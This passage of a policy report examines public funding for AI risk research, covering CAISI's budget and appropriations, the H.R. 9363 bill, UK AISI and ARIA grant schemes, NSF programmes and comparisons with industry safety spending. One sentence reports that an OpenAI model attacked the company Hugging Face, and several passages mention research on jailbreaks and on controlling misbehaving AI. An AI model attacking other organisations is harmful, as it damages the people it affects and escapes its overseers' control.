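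NIST presents the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and secure American "dominance" over foreign competitors, an aim that has little to do with AI risk as most researchers understand it. The government may learn more about competition than about danger from some of the planned work, such as assessing AI progress around the world. But the plans also cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and a test of whether a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack produces the same result whatever the official reason for running it.

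NIST wants to create 34 posts with the money, including five for AI research scientists, five for scientists who evaluate models and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. All the posts except three administrative ones would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST budgeted for 25 staff-years because it expected some posts to be vacant for part of the year. Pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, about a third of the increase. The largest other items are $3.0 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment.

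NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. From 2029, it expects to publish 12 a year with the increase, and five without it. The number of reports is a crude measure, because a report can be a brief comparison of two chatbots or the result of months of work on biological weapons. But it does show that officials think the present budget can support about one published report every three months.

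The same request would cut NIST's budget, excluding earmarks, by 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million. Earmarks are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, often in their own states or districts. More than half of the saving would come from ending a $175 million programme that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers and is unrelated to AI risk.

CAISI's expansion is the only programme increase in NIST's request. NIST's laboratories would lose $114.7 million, or 14%. Funding for biotechnology would fall by about a third, and funding for cybersecurity and privacy by 3%. Those cuts could hurt CAISI indirectly, because it has to study biological and cyber threats and could use the expertise of colleagues in both fields. It is hard to tell from the budget how much CAISI relies on them.

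### Where the appropriation stands in December 2026

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, as the American Educational Research Association reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*. The bill gives NIST $1.3 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. NIST calculates that this is $1,025.2 million without earmarks, well above the administration's request.

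Almost all the difference comes from the manufacturing programme, which the committee kept. The committee provided $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested. That total could include all of the increase for CAISI or none of it, because the committee could have moved money between laboratory programmes.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) produced its text six months later, on 12 November, and it is still marked as a draft for committee members to amend. The draft would provide $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither the House nor the Senate committee's summary gives a sum for CAISI, which is too small to be listed there. The 2026 sum appeared in the explanatory statement that the two chambers negotiated with the final bill, and a 2027 figure would count only after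 they reached a similar agreement.

That agreement looks unlikely before the new year. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, said in November that he was "not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done". He expected another stopgap until February or March, and the White House had suggested 31 March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards passing a stopgap together with the annual defence policy bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The text of a deal was not yet public.

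A stopgap until 31 March would keep CAISI on its old budget for half the fiscal year. If Congress then provided the full $27 million, NIST would have six months to fill 34 posts. The current stopgap also bars agencies from starting activities that had no funding in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section*. CAISI already tests frontier models, so the rule should not stop that work, but it could delay a new kind of programme.

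The November elections add to the uncertainty. Democrats will control the House from 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse. If Congress has not passed the 2027 appropriation by then, different people will negotiate it.

CAISI cannot plan ahead the way UK AISI can, since UK AISI knows its basic allocation until March 2030. CAISI was funded by a full-year stopgap in 2025, learned its 2026 budget more than three months late, and does not know its budget for the fiscal year that began two months ago. Larger budgets alone would not make its funding more predictable.

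### The bills to authorise a larger budget

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to give CAISI a basis in law. It now exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so a Commerce Secretary can rename or redirect it with an announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would require the department to have such a centre and would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032.

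The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for all the centre would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid delaying the bill.

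None of this money has been appropriated yet, and the appropriations committees that would have to provide it have different members and a fixed total to divide. An authorisation can help by giving supporters a figure to cite, but the administration has requested $27 million without one, which is more than the bill would authorise. H.R. 9363 will lapse on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first.

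Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are also working on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI a legal basis, add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. CAISI's funding could then matter more, because with fewer state rules the country would rely more on federal evidence and federal measures. The draft also ties CAISI's future to the dispute over state laws, which is much harder to settle than whether to fund a testing centre.

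Under H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), companies would share information with the centre voluntarily, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. The centre could not publish the information without the company's consent. The director could publish the centre's own evaluations but would not have to.

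These limits have a practical reason, since the centre could not compel companies to cooperate and they would probably share less if their answers could lead to a rule against them. The clause covers only what companies provide, so it might still let regulators rely on the centre's own tests of models already on sale. But the most useful evidence, about unreleased models and internal safety tests, would mostly come from companies. Under this bill, a government that says it needs evidence before it can regulate would pay to collect this evidence but could not use it to regulate.

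The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The Commerce Department then gave it a different name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre had no 2027 appropriation when it took this more ambitious-sounding name, and it still has none.

### What Kratsios told Congress

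Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is President Trump's chief science adviser. On 22 July 2026 Obernolte asked him at a hearing of the science committee whether CAISI had adequate resources. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios replied, according to FedScoop. He said the government struggled to recruit people who could test AI models because those people could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to be able to bring in talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

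Obernolte then said that CAISI truly needed "closer to $100 million a year". He argued that CAISI's work had become more urgent because one of OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed that week. FedScoop also reported that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the June meeting that she would have supported his $100 million amendment.

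Lofgren had signed the 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about the lack of evidence for catastrophic harm. Backing ten times CAISI's present budget is consistent with that position, as the consistency argument requires. Supporting the amendment was also easy, because it never came to a vote and would not have provided any money.

The administration had already asked for more money, which makes Kratsios's answer less of a concession. He did not endorse Obernolte's figure, but his point about recruitment applies to both sums. NIST plans to pay the new scientists at most $169,279, so a larger budget at the same pay would create more posts without making them more attractive. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment too.

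### The budget and the tasks

CAISI already has more assignments than one would expect from its budget. The administration expects it to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, examine them for cyber, chemical and biological threats, look for weaknesses in advanced Chinese models and track AI progress worldwide. The centre also writes voluntary guidelines and represents American interests in discussions abroad. NIST ties CAISI's work to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, and describes the demands on the centre as "rapidly expanding".

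H.R. 9363 lists seven duties for the centre's director, plus any other action needed to do the job. The first covers seven kinds of security problem, including leaked training data, stolen models and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The director would also have to arrange voluntary testing agreements, run classified and unclassified evaluations, help NIST's laboratories write standards, publish those standards, find out whether developers follow them, and compare American AI with that of rival countries. The centre would have 180 days to define which systems count as "frontier".

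Based on NIST's request, a new staff-year would cost about $203,000 in pay and benefits. At that rate, CAISI could employ about 49 people if it spent its whole $10 million on staff, with nothing left for computing, contracts or equipment. If it divided its money as NIST plans to divide the increase, it could employ about 16. Obernolte's $100 million, divided the same way, would pay for about 156.

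These figures are illustrations, not CAISI's actual staff numbers, which also depend on secondments and help from the rest of NIST. But UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a narrower job, with no comparable duty to write standards or assess foreign competitors. A team of 16 to 49 people seems unlikely to cover CAISI's duties in any depth.

A budget of $10 million meets the most lenient standard, since it funds some research, but it probably does not cover the cost of the assigned tasks. The best evidence is that the administration proposed nearly tripling the budget, and both the bill's Republican sponsor and the committee's senior Democrat wanted ten times as much. Nobody has published an estimate of the full cost of the tasks, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI budget unused, which is a reason for some caution, but that amount is small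 compared with the gap between $10 million and $100 million.

In April 2026, 26 organisations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum. The signatories of their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), included AI safety groups, two universities, the software company Workday and a software industry association. Industry support is not surprising, since a company that cooperates voluntarily may well prefer competent testers, and the signatories argued that good standards build public trust in AI. This support suggests that the companies' lobbying is not what has kept CAISI small.

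### Who is responsible for the small budget

The administration can say that it asked for more money for CAISI than Congress had ever provided. It kept an institute founded by its predecessor, and it proposed expanding only CAISI while cutting NIST's budget by more than a quarter. Congress received the request in April 2026 and has not acted on it.

In its request for 2026, the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million from the 2025 level, according to MeriTalk. It would be hard to build up a testing centre inside an agency losing more than a quarter of its budget, even if the centre's own funding were protected. The request for $27 million for CAISI in 2027 is a real change of priority, but it came more than two years after the institute began and is still about a third of UK AISI's basic allocation.

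Congress can defend its treatment of NIST as a whole well. For 2026 it rejected the proposed cuts and gave the agency $1,847.1 million. It also raised AI funding there from $51 million to $56 million, according to NIST. The final deal passed with large bipartisan majorities in both chambers, which was rare for a spending bill that year.

However, the headline total overstates Congress's support for NIST's own work, because more than a third of it, $663.2 million, was earmarked for outside projects. Without earmarks, NIST received $1,183.9 million, 2% more than in 2025, and the laboratories' funding fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The earmarks in NIST's research account alone came to $405.3 million. Many of those projects may have been worthwhile, and Congress restricts them to non-profit bodies whose work fits the agency's mission. But if Congress could find that much for its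 members' chosen projects, it could have afforded more than $10 million for CAISI.

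## Public grants for AI risk research

UK AISI and CAISI study AI risks mainly with their own staff. Governments also give grants to outside researchers, most of them in universities and non-profits. These grants are harder to add up than an institute's budget because funders seldom say how much of their AI funding is for studying risk. Most public money for AI goes on making systems more capable, applying them, or buying computers to run them.

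### What counts as AI risk research

UK Research and Innovation is Britain's largest public funder of research. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* allocates £1,584 million to AI over the four years from April 2026, rising from £244 million in the first year to £524 million in the last. About £1.1 billion of this is for government and social priorities, and £452 million is for supporting companies. The AI budget lines aren't broken down further, so they don't show how much is for risk research.

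UKRI announced its strategy for the money in February 2026. One of its six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", which would cover risk research, but the announcement gives no sum for it. The sums it does give are up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery, and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. UKRI also funds some work on risk, such as fellowships that place AI regulation and safety researchers in government departments. The published figures are compatible with 5% of UKRI's AI money going to risk, which would be about £20 million a year. They are also compatible with equal shares for the six priorities, which would give responsible AI £66 million a year, more than UK AISI's planned budget.

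A usable rule has to separate research on harm from research that makes AI safer as a side effect of improving it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, made this distinction in its 2023 call for AI safety proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy.

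A grant scheme counts as funding for AI risk research if every project it funds must aim to measure, explain or reduce harm from AI. Only the money that a general AI programme reserves for such projects counts. Contributions from companies and charities are not public funding. Public computing counts only if the funder reserves it for risk research.

This rule misses good work inside general programmes, such as UKRI's fellowships, so any annual total should include an allowance for it. It also counts work of little use to the ministers who asked for evidence. A project on safer self-driving cars easily qualifies, but reveals little about the general-purpose models the ministers said they did not understand.

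### UK AISI's smaller schemes

The institute's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, focused more on the places that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, than on the models themselves. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the whole fund at £8.5 million. The £4 million first phase would give about 20 projects up to £200,000 each. Topics included deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and AI systems that fail unexpectedly in finance.

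Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the programme was "building up empirical evidence of where AI models could pose risks". A government that wants evidence before it regulates should fund this kind of work. The institute chose 20 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The remaining £4.5 million was to come with later phases, but *Grants* lists no second phase.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025. It was open to universities and non-profits worldwide, and its topics included protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping humans in control of autonomous systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. The AI Security Institute normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, once researchers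 have reported on their progress. This protects taxpayers, but it means a small non-profit needs other money to cover the first month's wages.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

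The British fund began with £15 million (about $20 million), a large sum for this field, though some of it came from charities and companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

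OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments among the other backers. It does not say how much each gave or how much came from British taxpayers. Canada promised up to C$1 million, or about £0.5 million. Without the OpenAI and Canadian money, British public funding is at most £21 million, and the true figure is lower because other companies and charities contributed. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits on top of the cash, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handled Canada's share.

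The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about 7% of those submitted, won funding. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000, and funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the same rate would have cost about £18 million. Some of the 41 were presumably rejected on quality, but a shortage of willing researchers does not seem to have limited the programme.

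The institute described three of the winners in detail. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives, including what an AI system remembers or forgets, could keep it under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results are easier to predict. All three projects are attempts to make AI safer in the long run, and they are unlikely to help a minister decide next year whether a particular rule is necessary. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the institute did not explain in its announcement how it handled that connection.

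In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute both promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The Treasury's extra £120 million, announced in October, could pay for those.

Ministers have used the Alignment Project to defend their position on legislation. Lloyd cited it in a parliamentary answer and also said that the government would legislate on AI where needed, but "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". This position is closer to Sunak's than Labour's manifesto was. It also makes the lack of a second round more awkward, because the government was still asking for evidence when its largest grant scheme for producing it closed to new applicants.

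### Security research and ARIA

The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partnership of universities, companies and government. It received £8.22 million of public money, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. The money comes from the Integrated Security Fund, which is separate from UK AISI's budget. The minister who launched the laboratory said it would assess AI's effect on national security, according to Plexal, a company that manages the laboratory's links with industry.

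The laboratory, known as LASR, supports doctoral students and runs calls for research proposals. In March 2026 it opened a call on AI supply chains, where a model that a company downloads from someone else may contain hidden weaknesses. This work passes the test for risk research, although the laboratory also hopes to produce "commercial advantage".

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the biggest British programme, which is also the hardest to classify. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. One group of researchers would develop a formal language for describing the world and what counts as safe, and a non-profit would receive £18 million to build the machine learning to go with it. ARIA has funded more than 20 theory projects in universities, companies and non-profits.

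ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025, just before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He thought it was "more likely than not we'd select zero successful teams".

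The programme now concentrates on using AI to write critical software, such as firewalls, with computer-checked proofs that it is secure. This should protect people from AI-assisted cyberattacks, so it still counts as reducing harm. But Dalrymple also expects frontier companies to use ARIA's free tools to train models that reason better, which makes part of the programme capability research. Cancelling the £18 million strand was probably sensible, since it would have paid for work that companies were about to do anyway.

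### The American programmes

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the total, so the public share was about $7.5 million a year. That was less than 1% of the NSF's AI spending in fiscal 2023, which was $800 million or more according to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*. The NSF also supported "trustworthy AI" through other grants, so it spent more on AI risk than it put into this programme.

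In its first round, the NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. About half concerned robots, vehicles, power grids and other physical systems. Researchers at Princeton, for instance, planned a monitor that could step in when a self-driving car or home robot was about to do something unsafe. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. A Harvard project was to develop checks on systems like ChatGPT, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois was to test and enforce limits on what such systems generate. This balance is understandable because the call for proposals was published three months after ChatGPT came out, but the results will be least useful for the models that are now governments' main concern.

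The NSF has since archived the call. Its closest successor is *AI Forge*, a joint programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which is working with CAISI on it. The programme covers interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness against attack. Universities would lead the research, and a forum of companies, academics and officials would choose and fund it. DARPA expects the work to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, but any regulator would want to know about all three subjects. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. It has not stated a budget, so an annual total cannot yet include the programme.

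AI Forge also suggests that the Trump administration has some interest in AI risk, despite claims that it has none. The three subjects come from the administration's AI Action Plan and are closer to the concerns of safety researchers than most of what the NSF funded in 2023.

The NSF now spends "over $700 million each year" on AI in general, according to its page *Super Intelligence*, which it renamed after a September 2026 executive order required that term. The money also supports the National AI Research Resource Pilot, which gives researchers access to computing. The pilot can help people who study AI risk, but the counting rule excludes it because it also serves other kinds of research.

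### The proposed cuts to the NSF

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half its previous budget. The House bill would have provided $7 billion and the Senate bill $9 billion, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). Congress settled on $8.75 billion. The administration then asked for $4 billion for 2027, and a House subcommittee again proposed $7 billion, as FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reported. That would cut the NSF's budget by 20%. The research account would lose about 10%, according to the university association AAU. Until Congress passes a 2027 appropriation, the NSF, like CAISI, depends on the stopgap.

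Researchers have not received all the money that Congress provided for 2026. In July, members of the House science committee asked Michael Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He said he was not aware of the details and that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In November, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reported that the administration still appeared to be withholding science money at several agencies. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the committee from January, wants more specific laws on how agencies must spend the money.

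At the same July hearing, Kratsios promised $5 billion from the NSF, NASA and other agencies to promote the use of AI in science, 250 times the whole budget of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The White House has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, decide which projects get federal grants. Kratsios said that awards would still go by merit and that the present system produced too few groundbreaking ideas. Thousands of scientists have objected to the proposal. Under it, researchers whose findings might support regulation that the administration opposes would risk having appointees reject their applications, even if the research budget grew.

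### California's unfunded consortium

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, an AI law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Between the two decisions, a state working group of experts and academics published the kind of advice he had said he wanted. SB 53 mostly concerns disclosure. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes transparency reports by developers and a system for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents.

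SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A 14-member consortium is to design it and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. But the consortium cannot form until the Legislature appropriates money, and it had appropriated none by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. One group has used Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects, to ask for donations to write the report (*CalCompute framework report research funding*).

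Little money followed California's call for evidence, but Newsom signed SB 53 without waiting for a large research programme. Incident reports can also supply evidence that grants would not. The charge of inconsistency is therefore weaker against him than against a government that postpones both the law and the research. Even if the state funded CalCompute, it would be only partly relevant to risk research, because its purpose is to advance the development and use of AI in general.

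### Canada and the European Union

Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project supports four Canadian research projects with up to C$165,000 a year each, or up to C$660,000 a year in total, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The money comes from the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so it is a minor part of a wider national effort. Joining a foreign scheme let Canada use British reviewers and avoid setting up its own competition for four grants.

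The comparison by Casper and his colleagues showed that the European Union relies more on legal powers. A grant total would therefore understate how much the EU can find out, because a company that has to register a model or document its risks bears most of the cost.

### How long a grant takes to produce evidence

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are an example of how the time adds up. The institute first advertised them as "fast grants" in the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024).

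| Step | Date | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 May 2024 | 0 |
| Applications open | 15 October 2024 | 5 |
| Applications close | 26 November 2024 | 6 |
| Winners chosen | End of January 2025 (planned) | 8 |
| Grants begin | February 2025 (planned) | 9 |
| Projects end | February 2026 (if they began on time) | 21 |

The last date follows from the 12-month term in C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. There is no separate step for hiring, although a university will rarely advertise a research post before it is sure of the funding. If recruitment takes three months, a new researcher has nine months to do the work. Journal publication can take several more months after the project ends.

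When Dalrymple explained ARIA's change of plan, he referred to four or five frontier models from roughly the previous year. At that rate, companies would release seven to nine models in the 21 months between the announcement of the Systemic grants and the end of the projects. A study of how often a particular model gives dangerous advice could therefore be out of date by the time anyone read it.

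American grants take longer because the projects are longer. The NSF published its call on 27 February 2023, closed the first round on 26 May, and had announced the awards by 1 November, when they appeared in the Benton Institute's *NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* (2023). The awards came within about eight months of the call, but a four-year project from that round will not finish until late 2027. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to awards, and more than five of those came after applications closed on 10 September 2025.

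Funders can shorten some of this time. The Challenge Fund aimed to reach a decision about ten weeks after a researcher applied. ARIA now accepts applications at any time, reviews them every quarter and has its cybersecurity teams work in eight-week stages. Faster selection leaves less time to help applicants improve their proposals, which UK AISI did for part of those five months.

Grants are a poor way to find out what the newest model can do, which UK AISI and CAISI can test themselves. They are better suited to developing methods for measuring risk, or theories of how training shapes a model's behaviour. Delay matters less for this work because the results should still be useful when the next model arrives. But a government that makes legislation depend on such research has to fund it about two years before it expects to decide.

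### Annual totals for Britain and the United States

Britain spends between £19 million and £56 million a year on public grants for AI risk research, and the United States spends between $4 million and $40 million. The ranges are wide because neither UKRI nor the NSF separates risk research from the rest of its AI spending.

| Programme | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's three schemes | £8 million | £17 million |
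| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £3 million | £4 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £8 million | £15 million |
| Share of UKRI's general AI money | £0 | £20 million |
| **Britain** | **£19 million** | **£56 million** |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $4 million | $5 million |
| Share of NSF's general AI money | $0 | $35 million |
| **United States** | **$4 million** | **$40 million** |

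For UK AISI, both figures spread the money over two years. The low figure includes only the first phase of the Systemic grants and half of the Alignment Project's original £15 million, a guess at the British public share. The high figure includes the full £8.5 million for the Systemic grants and £21 million for the Alignment Project. The security laboratory's £8.22 million is spread over three years in the low figure and two in the high one. For ARIA, the low figure leaves out the cancelled £18 million and spreads the rest over five years, while the high figure spreads all £59 million over four.

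The American figures spread the $15 million of public money in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme over either three or four years. The high totals for both countries assume that 5% of general AI funding goes to risk research. The figures omit AI Forge because it has no published budget. They also omit other programmes run by DARPA and by IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

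UK AISI's grants probably come largely out of its budget, so adding them to its £60 million would count the same money twice. The institute and the other British programmes together come to between £71 million and £99 million a year, excluding the extra £120 million. CAISI's $10 million brings the American total to between $14 million and $50 million, or about £11 million to £38 million. Even adding all of the roughly $45 million that NIST spends on other AI research would raise the highest American figure to only about £71 million, the same as the lowest British one.

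## Public budgets set beside industry spending

Four American technology companies expect capital expenditure of about $730 billion in 2026. UK AISI and CAISI together have about $90 million a year, or about one dollar for every 8,000 the companies spend. The companies' money is for data centres, while the institutes' budgets fund research on the AI systems that run in them. The institutes' combined budget is perhaps a thirteenth of the cost of the computing that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses for its own safety research.

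### What the companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four spent more than $210 billion, or 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion, so they expect to spend nearly three times as much in 2026.

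Much of this money has little to do with the most advanced models. Amazon's forecast includes warehouses, and the cloud companies rent computing to all kinds of customers. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half.

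Anthropic, a leading developer, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion of that on computing and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), more than the $8.9 billion it spent on them in the entire first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year on computing, compared with $433 million in 2023.

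The company also disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments run over about two decades, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so the total is not comparable to an annual budget. The average is about $45 billion a year, though AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due in the next 12 months. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

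Adding these commitments to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count many of the same chips twice. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business, and Google builds data centres partly to serve customers like Anthropic.

Anthropic's spending on research and development (R&D) is harder to separate out, because the company uses its computing both to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers. If half of the $40 billion spent on computing goes to development, an assumption made here to show the scale, Anthropic spends about $20 billion a year on computing for R&D, excluding researchers' pay. Its total R&D spending can't exceed its operating expenses, which are about $70 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI, Google and Meta also develop frontier models, so the industry's R&D spending must be well above Anthropic's.

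### What companies and donors spend on safety research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Six per cent of $20 billion a year is $1.2 billion. If that is right, Anthropic spends about $23 million a week on computing for safety, more than twice CAISI's annual budget.

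The $1.2 billion estimate could easily be wrong. It extrapolates from a single week and assumes that half the computing goes to R&D. Safety computing would cost about $0.7 billion if that share were 30% and about $1.7 billion if it were 70%. Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work, and some of it may be work any company would do to make a product reliable.

The estimate may also be too low as a measure of effort, because it leaves out researchers' pay. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing does not show how much work goes into it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet verify the 6%, but the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding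 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Estimates for the industry as a whole are weaker, and several are based on headcounts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the companies' staffing and concluded that their investment in safety jobs looked "like a rounding error" compared with the money for making systems more powerful. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* covers a wider range of organisations, but its author guessed what fraction of some organisations' staff worked on AI safety. After a reader pointed out that it included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, the author agreed to add more companies.

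Headcounts also leave out computing, which at Anthropic may well cost more than the people who use it. Six per cent is a small share of a very large R&D budget, but it is still a substantial amount of money.

*Safety Spending at Scale* puts total safety spending in 2025 at roughly $700 million to $1.25 billion, with $400 million to $700 million coming from frontier AI companies, $150 million to $250 million from philanthropists, $100 million to $200 million from governments and the rest from universities. These figures look like guesses, and the one for philanthropy is probably much too low.

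The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in donations for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026.

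The 2026 figures involve a good deal of guesswork. A running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million in December to $266 million in June. The bulletin's compiler doubled that rise to get a 2026 figure of about $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate based on $130 million of grants so far. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is too low because it covers only grants it has made public. The table also overstates funding by counting money twice when one funder gives through another.

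A bigger problem is that "AI safety" funding also includes donations for policy work, training courses and campaigns, which may be valuable but do not measure or explain a risk. Transformer put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million a year. Open Philanthropy's giving has grown since then, but the wider definition probably accounts for most of the gap between that figure and $400 million.

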